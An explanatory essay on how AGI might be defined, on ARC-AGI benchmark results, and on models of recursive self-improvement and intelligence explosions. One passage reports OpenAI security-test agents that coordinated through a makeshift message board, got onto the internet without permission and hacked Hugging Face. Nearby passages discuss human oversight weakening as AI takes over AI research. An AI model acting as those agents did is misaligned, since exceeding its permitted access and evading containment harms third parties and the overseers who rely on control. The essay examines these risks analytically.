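In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet also defined intelligence by learning, but by how efficient it is. In the passage that Goldfeder and colleagues quote, Chollet calls intelligence "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, given what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Leaving out some terms, the measure is an average over tasks of

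$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. The first is far more intelligent by this measure. A program whose engineers built in a winning strategy gets little credit for winning. Chollet's full definition also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so, like Υ, it is not computable.

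The ARC-AGI tests are a practical substitute. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs them, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The first two versions consist of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a rule, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is, so that stored facts help little.

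*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two to ten members of the public attempted each task in ARC-AGI-2 without any training, and at least two solved it. This shows that people can solve every task, but not that a typical person can solve them all. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25%, and that three other teams passed 85%.

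Progress on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version released in March 2026, was even faster. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May, reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% came four months later, and according to Faisal its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has now scored 100% with the same kind of set-up. The best entry in the 2026 contest scored 72.56%.

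ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting actions. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the standard for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. Leaving out people who gave up makes the standard harder for AI to meet. Astra needed 52% fewer actions per level than the human median, on average. Once the strongest models work out how a game behaves, they usually play it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could finish the games, because it thought AI would need to explore more.

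Much of the earlier shortfall came from forgetting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level on the official leaderboard. The company's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. Astra's results fit this explanation. With ARC Prize's standard software, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning.

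Chollet accepts such settings if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That seems fair, since a person taking the test doesn't have to forget their reasoning after every move.

Some contest entries make the learning easy to inspect. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that tries a few actions, then writes down the rules it has confirmed and the hypotheses it has ruled out. The system learns a game only through these notes and its current context, and nobody trains its network on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

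Current AI can learn unfamiliar games efficiently, at least when the games are small and predictable. But the number of actions measures only the experience a system gains during the test. Chollet's formula also has prior knowledge in the denominator, and Astra had an enormous amount of training before it saw its first game. People have prior knowledge from evolution and decades of life, and nobody has a good way to measure that and Astra's training on the same scale. Astra's score therefore doesn't answer Bach's objection. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that AIXI, as a method of learning, should be compared with a model's architecture and training method, unless AIXI gets the same training data first.

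### Are people general?

If generality is the ability to learn anything, people may not have it either. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, argued in a December 2025 podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks people seem general to themselves because they don't notice the problems they can't handle. For instance, he says they are bad at chess because they can't hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory.

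Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he said that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so in principle they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess, science and the 747.

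LeCun answered in a February 2026 paper with Goldfeder and other colleagues. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, and argue that it wouldn't matter much if brains were, because a person with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

LeCun is right that what a system could do with unlimited resources is a poor test. A very slow program that tried every possible solution would pass it, and few people would call it intelligent. But LeCun's own standard is too strict for any finite system to meet. Hassabis's point about chess and aeroplanes is better evidence, because it concerns what people have learned with limited brains and time. People have solved problems far beyond those their ancestors faced, which is a good reason to call them highly general, even if there is much they could never learn.

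### A proposal to drop AGI as a goal

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to stop aiming for AGI. They say a useful goal has to be achievable, consistent and measurable, and that every popular definition fails at least one of these tests. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unachievable, because no finite system could do well in all computable environments. They say Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is inconsistent, because it uses a well-educated adult as the standard for generality and people aren't general. They reject even Chollet's definition, since he admits that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense".

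Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, an AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect specialised systems to give the best results, and think that developers shouldn't use the same AI to predict protein structures and fold laundry.

One of their arguments for specialisation is the "no free lunch" theorem that no learning method is best for every problem. The theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, including those with no pattern to learn. If simpler environments count for more, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, some agents do better on average than others. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a broadly capable learner in a world with regularities.

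Goldfeder and colleagues' practical argument is stronger. A system with limited capacity may do worse at each task if it has to learn many unrelated ones, and AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins. Yet a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has both proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Goldfeder and colleagues say that models which send different inputs through different parts of the network are already specialising internally. If that counts as specialisation, a single general-purpose model can follow their advice, and it isn't clear what they are asking developers to change.

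The new goal also has some of the faults that Goldfeder and colleagues find in the old ones. It still refers to every task people can do. It limits the other tasks to useful ones, but the paper does not define "useful". And someone has to choose which skills to test when measuring how quickly a system learns new ones.

### What outsiders can check

Task lists still have a practical advantage because users and regulators can observe whether a system meets the threshold. A brilliant learner that has no knowledge yet poses no immediate danger, but a system that already knows how to break into computer networks does, even if it learns slowly.

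A regulator can also use a system's learning ability to judge how long a test result will remain valid. If the system can pick up new skills after its release, a list of what it could do when tested may soon be out of date.

ARC-AGI-3 shows that outsiders can observe learning too, since anyone can count actions. But ARC Prize had to select the games, decide which software was fair and use human players as the baseline. People who write task lists face much the same choices, including how to compare AI with humans. In practice the two views also overlap, since the levels that Morris, Legg and colleagues proposed already require learning new skills.

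The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, which real-world situations often lack. ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmarks could test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement.

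## The view that self-directed improvement is decisive

AI research is a skill like any other, so a system that is good enough at learning could learn it and then work on its own successor. Some researchers think the most important distinction in AI development is between systems that people improve and systems that improve themselves, because a system that could improve itself might not stay at any level of ability for long.

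### From Good's argument to a rate equation

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion takes up only a few lines. In full, it has five steps:

1. Suppose people build a machine that is better than anyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is a better designer than any person.
3. People managed to design this machine, so a better designer can design a better one.
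4. The better machine can do the same, and so can each of its successors.
5. The improvements stay large enough, and come fast enough, to leave human intelligence far behind.

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good only implies that each machine would design the next. A more serious gap is Good's assumption that the improvements stay large. He thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it may not if ideas become harder to find. A tenth-generation machine could be a superb designer and still improve its successor very little, because the easy improvements have already been made.

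The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started Good's argument from a less capable machine. His "seed AI", which he began describing in 2001, needs only enough understanding of its own design to improve it, and gains the rest of its intelligence by doing so. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" plausibly comes from this work. Zhang and colleagues explain that Yudkowsky used the phrase in Yampolskiy's strong sense, in which a program that rewrites its code to play better chess qualifies only if the rewrite also helps it find the next one.

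The strictest version is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change is beneficial. This requirement rules out changes that are harmful by the program's own standard, but it also rules out some good changes because the program can't find a proof for them. People who build self-improving systems today test changes on benchmarks instead.

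In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave a name to the assumption that Good had left unargued. The "proportionality thesis" is that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, 25 generations multiply intelligence by more than ten. But Chalmers also described how the thesis could fail. If a 10% gain led to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%. (Both calculations assume a scale on which "10% more intelligent" has a definite meaning, and nobody has a practical one.)

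The proportionality thesis doesn't mention time, so it is compatible with an explosion that takes centuries. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* adds a rate:

$$\text{rate of improvement in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort spent on improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the system itself supplies most of the design effort. Until then, progress depends mainly on the number and skill of the people working on it. Afterwards, each gain in the system's intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain.

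If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises fast enough, progress slows even though the designer keeps getting better. The equation therefore identifies two quantities that someone would have to measure, effort and recalcitrance, but it doesn't settle whether there would be an explosion.

### Why it matters who does the research

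Under human-led engineering, the supply of researchers comes from outside the loop. Universities train them and companies hire them, and a better AI model gives them better tools without creating any more of them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. (The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic.)

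Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest way a fully automated workforce would grow: better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Chan and colleagues estimate that even today's rate of efficiency gains would expand such a workforce a hundredfold in months or years.

Other technologies have also contributed to their own improvement. Engineers use fast chips to run the software that helps them design faster ones. But people still do most of the work, and the number of engineers doesn't double when chips become twice as fast. AI could take over a growing share of the work of improving AI, and each advance would then speed up more of the process.

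The automated workforce could also be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day. In one set of AI research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. That implies a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models, which may be optimistic.

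Copying accounts for much of this. Raising and educating a human researcher takes decades, but a company can duplicate an AI along with everything it has learned. It can also run the AI faster on better hardware. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff modeled an explosion driven by speed alone. Suppose AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on those computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The total time approaches four years but never exceeds it.

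People would also have fewer chances to intervene. When researchers design each new model themselves, they have to understand a good deal about it, and they can stop if something looks wrong. As Chan and colleagues point out, people who no longer do the research lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. A badly behaved system could then pass its faults on to its successors.

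Requiring human approval may not prevent this. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares the people approving each step to a judge deciding on bail who sees only that an algorithm has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in familiar cases, engineers are unlikely to overrule a superhuman AI that has endorsed an even more capable one. Ord adds that larger jumps between models would leave society less time to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones.

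Some AI agents have already escaped the limits people set for them. OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents security tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is evidence that containment can fail, but it doesn't show that automated research would corrupt later models, because these agents weren't designing a successor.

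### A model of the loop

Economists have a standard model of how research produces technology, and several groups have adapted it to AI. In its simplest form, it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = L \cdot A^{1-b}$$

- A is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given computer can do.
- L is research effort, for example the number of researchers.
- b measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

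Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency as L/A^b. Like Bostrom's equation, this is effort divided by difficulty.

The returns to research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and they equal 1/b. If r = 1.2, b is about 0.83. Whenever efficiency doubles, the difficulty grows by a factor of 2^0.83, or 1.78. With a fixed human staff, L stays the same, so each doubling takes 78% longer than the last.

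If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Effort then grows by a factor of 2 while difficulty still grows by only 1.78, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take about 9.2 times as long as the first.

At r = 0.8, difficulty grows by a factor of 2.38 per doubling. Even with AI researchers, effort grows more slowly than that, so each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. The dividing line is r = 1, where effort and difficulty grow equally fast.

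The last two columns below show how long a thousandfold gain in efficiency (ten doublings) would take, in multiples of the first doubling.

| r | Change in doubling time, fixed human staff | Change in doubling time, AI researchers | Ten doublings, fixed human staff | Ten doublings, AI researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 138% longer | 19% longer | 4,200 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 100% longer | No change | 1,023 | 10 |
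| 1.2 | 78% longer | 11% shorter | 411 | 6.3 |
| 1.9 | 44% longer | 28% shorter | 85 | 3.4 |

Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months as the current doubling time of training efficiency. If the first doubling took that long and r were 1.2, a thousandfold gain would take AI researchers a little over two years and a fixed human staff about 154 years. The human figure is too high because AI companies keep hiring. If the staff grows at a steady rate, so does efficiency, which at r = 1.2 doubles 1.2 times each time the staff doubles. But that can only continue until the companies run out of people to hire.

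The table also shows that the pace of progress changes less sharply at r = 1 than it first appears. At r = 0.8 there is no explosion, but AI researchers would still achieve the thousandfold gain in about nine years, which a fixed human staff could not do on any realistic timescale.

Progress can accelerate even if AI doesn't do all the research. At r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if total research effort grows by more than 78% per doubling, whether or not people contribute part of that effort. The model doesn't represent who chooses the goals or approves the results, so human involvement matters in the model only if it limits how fast total effort can grow.

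### What the model assumes

The result for AI researchers depends on several simplifications:

- A doubling of efficiency doubles the useful research effort, so a larger workforce doesn't duplicate its own work or run short of things to do in parallel.
- No other input holds research back, whether computing power for experiments, data, or tasks that only people can do.
- Improvements become harder to find at the same rate throughout, with no ceiling.
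- Researchers can use each improvement as soon as they find it.

No real process could fit infinitely many doublings into a finite time. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits. Researchers who use such models generally expect them to hold at first and then fail, much as exponential growth describes a population until it runs out of food. The dispute is about how much improvement would happen before then, and the philosopher David Thorstad, among others, doubts that it would be much.

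Ord also objects to the assumption that improvements take effect immediately. AI improves in discrete rounds: a system does research, engineers or other AIs build the results into a new system, and that system starts the next round. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If every round takes at least a month, a year can contain at most twelve, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. An infinite gain in finite time would require the rounds to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total length stays finite, as in Solomonoff's example, where each round takes half as long as the one before.

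This doesn't rule out very fast growth. Suppose AI efficiency starts at 10 on some scale and each round squares it. After four rounds it is 10 to the power 16, even if every round takes a full year. Ord concludes that a strong feedback loop normally produces growth that is faster than any exponential but doesn't become infinite in a finite time. The figure of 9.2 doublings' worth of time is therefore best read as a sign that the model predicts acceleration, rather than as a date.

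Ord also objects to calling the result an intelligence explosion. In the model, A measures efficiency, so a thousandfold gain means a thousand times as many AI researchers of the same ability. Such a workforce is closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence than to a better kind of mind. Chan and colleagues point out that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, an AI that also became more intelligent could make faster progress than the model predicts, though nobody knows how to represent intelligence in the model's equation.

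### Estimates of r

When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the first growth rate divided by the second. Cunningham and colleagues have collected estimates of both. One study found that the efficiency of training language models triples every year. The staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year. If staff numbers are a good measure of effort, r is 1.6 when they double each year and exactly 1 when they triple. Another estimate is that overall efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would put r between 2.1 and 3.3. Even if none of these estimates is mistaken, the choice between them can move r from 1 to 3.3, which is most of the range that matters.

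Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Chan and colleagues report the paper's central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. All three central estimates are above 1, but two of the intervals extend below 1. Ho and Whitfill consider an explosion plausible on these figures but warn that the underlying data are very imperfect. For instance, they measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field.

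Such estimates may also be too high. AI companies' computing power grew rapidly over the same period as their staff, and some improvements, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models), help much more with a lot of computing power. Attributing all the progress to researchers therefore overstates what they could achieve on fixed hardware. On the other hand, most estimates cover only the initial training of models, which could make them too low because they omit gains from further training and better software around the model. Chan and colleagues don't claim to know which effect is larger.

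Chan and colleagues also estimate how quickly progress would accelerate. Their version of the model has a second parameter for how much progress increases when more researchers work at once. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's figures, they find that each doubling would take 24% less time than the last, and that the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about 17 months.

Those averages imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6, whereas economists usually assume that the rate less than doubles because people get in one another's way. Growth in computing power may explain some of the difference. If r were still about 1.4 but progress were proportional to the number of researchers, each doubling would take 18% less time than the one before, and the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months. Progress would still accelerate, though at a different pace,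 because whether it accelerates depends only on whether r is above 1.

These calculations begin once AI has taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the current mix of people and AI is enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. For that to happen, they calculate, a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the figure for recent models is 9% and rising.

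Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, drop the assumption of fixed hardware. They also include research in other sectors and the extra income from AI that can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if all these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. The loops outside software therefore make an explosion easier to reach, although Ord's point about generation times also applies to this simulation.

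### Recursive criticality

The idea that such a process has a threshold is older than Good's paper. In the late 1940s John von Neumann considered machines that build other machines. He argued that below a certain level of complexity each machine could only build simpler ones, but that above it machines could build others more complex than themselves. (Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models may face a similar threshold, which would depend on how completely a system can represent its own workings.)

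Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a threshold for AI development as a whole, including the people, computers and tests involved. It resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which determines whether each infection leads to more than one new infection. The formula is

$$R_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

- a is how much a small gain in AI ability could raise the productivity of later research.
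- χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, integration and training, and reaches the next system.
- σ (sigma) is how much harder the next gain becomes.

Suppose a small gain makes research 30% more productive, 60% of the benefit reaches the next system, and the next gain is 12% harder. Then R is 0.6 × 0.30 / 0.12, or 1.5. Because R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds. If R were below 1, the later improvements would get smaller and smaller.

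The growth model is the special case in which AI does all the research, every improvement reaches the next system, and there is no delay, so R equals r. Burtsev's version adds the cases in between. For example, a company could raise R by testing its AI's ideas more efficiently, without making the AI more capable or removing people from the process.

R also has no fixed relation to how capable AI is or how fast it is advancing. Spending more on research speeds up progress, but in Burtsev's basic model it leaves R unchanged. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence that AI has begun to amplify its own development, and a system that has just crossed the threshold may look no different than before. The speed of progress is still limited after the threshold is crossed. If a round takes six months and R is 1.5, an initial advantage can grow by at most 50% every six months, however much the developer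 spends.

Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback and placed AGI and superintelligence at arbitrary points on a scale of ability. In the simulation without feedback, AGI arrives in 24 years, a figure chosen to match expert surveys.

| Potential gain from feedback (a) | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
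| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a = 0.5, R never reaches 1, yet feedback still shortens the step from AGI to superintelligence by about 19 years. With a = 3, R rises slightly above 1, then falls below it well before AGI because further gains have become too hard, but the early lead persists. These are illustrations, not forecasts, since nobody has measured a, χ or σ. They show that feedback can matter a great deal without a lasting explosion, and that it affects the step after AGI much more than the date of AGI.

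An industry can also cross the threshold collectively. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and another 0.4 from the other's ideas and tools. Neither could sustain amplification alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. No single system would then be improving itself in any ordinary sense, and someone who inspected each laboratory separately would not find the feedback loop between them.

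### Designs, data and division of labour

In the growth model, all improvement is a rise in one number. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms of improvement and compare each to a way people became more capable.

AI can improve the next generation of AI by designing better code, model architectures or chips. The human counterpart is genetic evolution, which is very slow. AI can change its own design much faster, so this mechanism could matter far more for AI than it has for people in the last few hundred thousand years.

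AI systems can improve themselves by producing better data. They use computing power to work on hard problems, producing proofs, software, simulations and written reasoning. Later systems train on this material or look it up, so they don't have to repeat the work, just as people build on earlier work through books and teaching. AlphaZero improved in this way while its basic design stayed the same.

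**Better division of labour** lets specialised agents do the same work with fewer resources. The resources saved can run more agents, which can specialise further. Genewein and colleagues remark that even with every physics book available, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food.

Most people who discuss self-improvement have better designs in mind, and these fit the growth model most easily. Better data may already be contributing, because companies can train new models on the reasoning of earlier ones, including reasoning produced while solving users' problems. This doesn't require any AI to work as a researcher. The evidence for division of labour is weaker, because today's groups of agents often gain mainly from working in parallel, and a "specialist" is often the same model with different instructions.

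All three need a way to tell whether a change is an improvement. That is easy in chess, where the rules determine who has won, but much harder for general intelligence.

### Whether AGI implies self-improvement

Whether an AGI could improve itself depends on how one defines AGI. People do AI research, so a system that matched even the best people at every task could do it too. The median person can't do AI research, so a system that only matched the median person would qualify as AGI under Genewein and colleagues' definition without being able to improve itself. The same is true of a system that only met Hendrycks and colleagues' standard of a well-educated adult. Morris and colleagues set a higher bar by comparing AI with people who have the relevant skill, but a system has to meet that bar only on most tasks, and AI research could be one of the exceptions.

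Genewein and colleagues still find it plausible that AGI would play a significant part in AI research. Even if it were no better than human researchers, developers could run many copies of it at high speed.

A system that can do AI research won't necessarily do it. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. A company could still keep people in charge, or a law could require it to. Even if AI took over all the research, progress would keep accelerating only if the returns were high enough. An AGI could therefore improve itself, with smaller gains each time, and never become a superintelligence.

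The opposite case, in which a system can improve AI software but lacks broader abilities, is at least as likely. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and their condition for accelerating software progress depends only on the narrow ones. A system could be excellent at designing and testing training methods, and so start the loop, but unable to run a hospital or negotiate a contract. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over, since it is done mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success.

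Such a system might become general as it improved, because better training methods could help it with every other task. AGI would then be a product of the self-improvement loop instead of its starting point. But progress in other fields may need data that no algorithm can supply, such as the results of slow experiments in biology. In that case, the system could keep getting better at AI research, at least for a time, and remain narrow.

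Self-improvement is a poor definition of AGI, even if it turns out to matter more than AGI does. It would count a program that could only refine its own training code as AGI, and exclude a system that could do every human job but whose owners never let it work on AI.

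## The view that progress stays human-led engineering

AI could do a large share of AI research without any system directing its own development. People and institutions would still choose the problems, pay for the computers and judge the results, while AI did more and more of the work in between.

Researchers who expect progress to stay human-led differ in how much of the intelligence explosion idea they reject. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts that AI progress could become extremely fast but denies that one self-improving system would drive it. The economist Robin Hanson has argued much the same. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that progress would keep accelerating for long. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue mainly that AI will affect the world slowly, however fast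 laboratory research advances.

### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, starts from the work of AI developers, who devise training algorithms, build benchmarks, search for better network designs and design chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none requires a system that can do everything, so a company can automate them one at a time with separate programs, which Drexler calls services. A better chip speeds up the search for network designs, and a better network may help design the next chip. The technology as a whole improves recursively without any program rewriting itself.

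Drexler's example of a service is a translation system. It may need vast knowledge of the world to translate well, but not knowledge of how to build translation systems. A separate service can build those, with far more time and computing power than any translation needs, and developers can test each new version before anyone uses it. Similarly, a self-driving car doesn't have to learn from its own journeys, because the manufacturer can pool millions of miles of driving a day, train new software centrally and send it to every car. Drexler concludes that a single self-improving agent would be harder to build than a set of services and would offer nothing extra.

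On this view, progress could still be fast. Drexler reasons that if people can automate any given task in AI research, they can eventually automate all of them, and he sees no obvious limit to the resulting pace. He thinks the usual focus on self-improving agents has made people complacent, because they are waiting for a kind of system that an intelligence explosion doesn't need. People would keep control by guiding and monitoring the research from outside the loop, without having to approve every step.

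Developers have followed only half of this design. They still build each new model in a separate process and test it before release, much as Drexler described. But the best models of 2026 are general-purpose, and the same model that answers customers' questions can also write training code and run experiments. Companies evidently see value in combining many services in one system, so AI products are much less separate from the systems that develop them than Drexler expected.

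Hanson's argument comes from a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might find a few key insights, start improving its own AI and soon overtake everyone else. Hanson replied that powerful technology mostly comes from very many small improvements, which many groups find and then sell to or copy from one another. To pull far ahead, one project would have to improve faster on its own than the rest of the world combined. Farming and industry each made the economy grow much faster without giving any single farm or factory control of the world.

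Hanson expected acceleration too. In an essay from the same year, he extrapolated from those two transitions and suggested that intelligent machines might cut the world economy's doubling time from the then-current 15 years or so to between a week and a month.

AI development has turned out more concentrated than most industries. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, counts two or three laboratories that have the best models and can afford to build the next ones. Still, these laboratories are large organisations that compete with each other and depend on many suppliers, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to a lone project that outgrows the world. Sharing ideas doesn't prevent acceleration. In Burtsev's example, two laboratories could sustain amplification only because each used the other's ideas.

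### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad grants that AI may reach the human level. He objects to the assumption that it would then keep improving at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad points out that world population once seemed to be growing in a similar way. In a well-known model from 1960, it became infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and there are now about eight billion people.

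Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because research is like fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty new drugs approved by US regulators. By the 2000s, it led to less than one, because earlier researchers had already found the easier drugs. AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, since it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it.

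*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provides the best-known figures. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Thorstad reports their finding that the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry kept up that pace only by spending far more on research. That increase undermines one of Bostrom's arguments. He supposed that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that they become easier to improve as they get better.

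But the eighteenfold figure is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks. Those 43 years contained about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the last. If every doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, as it would with a fully automated workforce, effort would have grown much faster than difficulty and progress would have sped up. In the growth model's terms, r was about 5. Estimates of r for AI software are much lower, and some of their ranges extend below 1, so Thorstad could still be right about AI.

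Thorstad also doubts that more computing power brings proportionally more intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance.

Whether progress is linear, however, depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. There is no agreed scale for intelligence, so it is hard for either side to say how fast it grows.

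Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that its defenders haven't supported well enough, though he doesn't claim it is impossible. Chalmers, for instance, defended the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Turing's design ability was only somewhat greater, but he designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas had not yet been found, so it can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement.

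The claim that a shorter burst of growth will occur needs much less evidence, and Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not severely hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. His argument is therefore stronger against growth through many orders of magnitude than against the first few doublings.

### The slowest part sets the pace

Even if ideas were easy to find, the slowest steps would still limit how fast research could go. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That work now takes 9 days and the rest still takes 10, so the project takes 19 days and goes 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so it can never go more than ten times faster.

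Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If p is the share of the work that speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes, the whole speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
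| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Once AI does a task very quickly, the overall speedup depends more on the task's share of the work than on how fast AI does it. In the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineers' work before AI. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. If AI did all the coding instantly and nothing else changed, software development would be only 1.5 times as fast.

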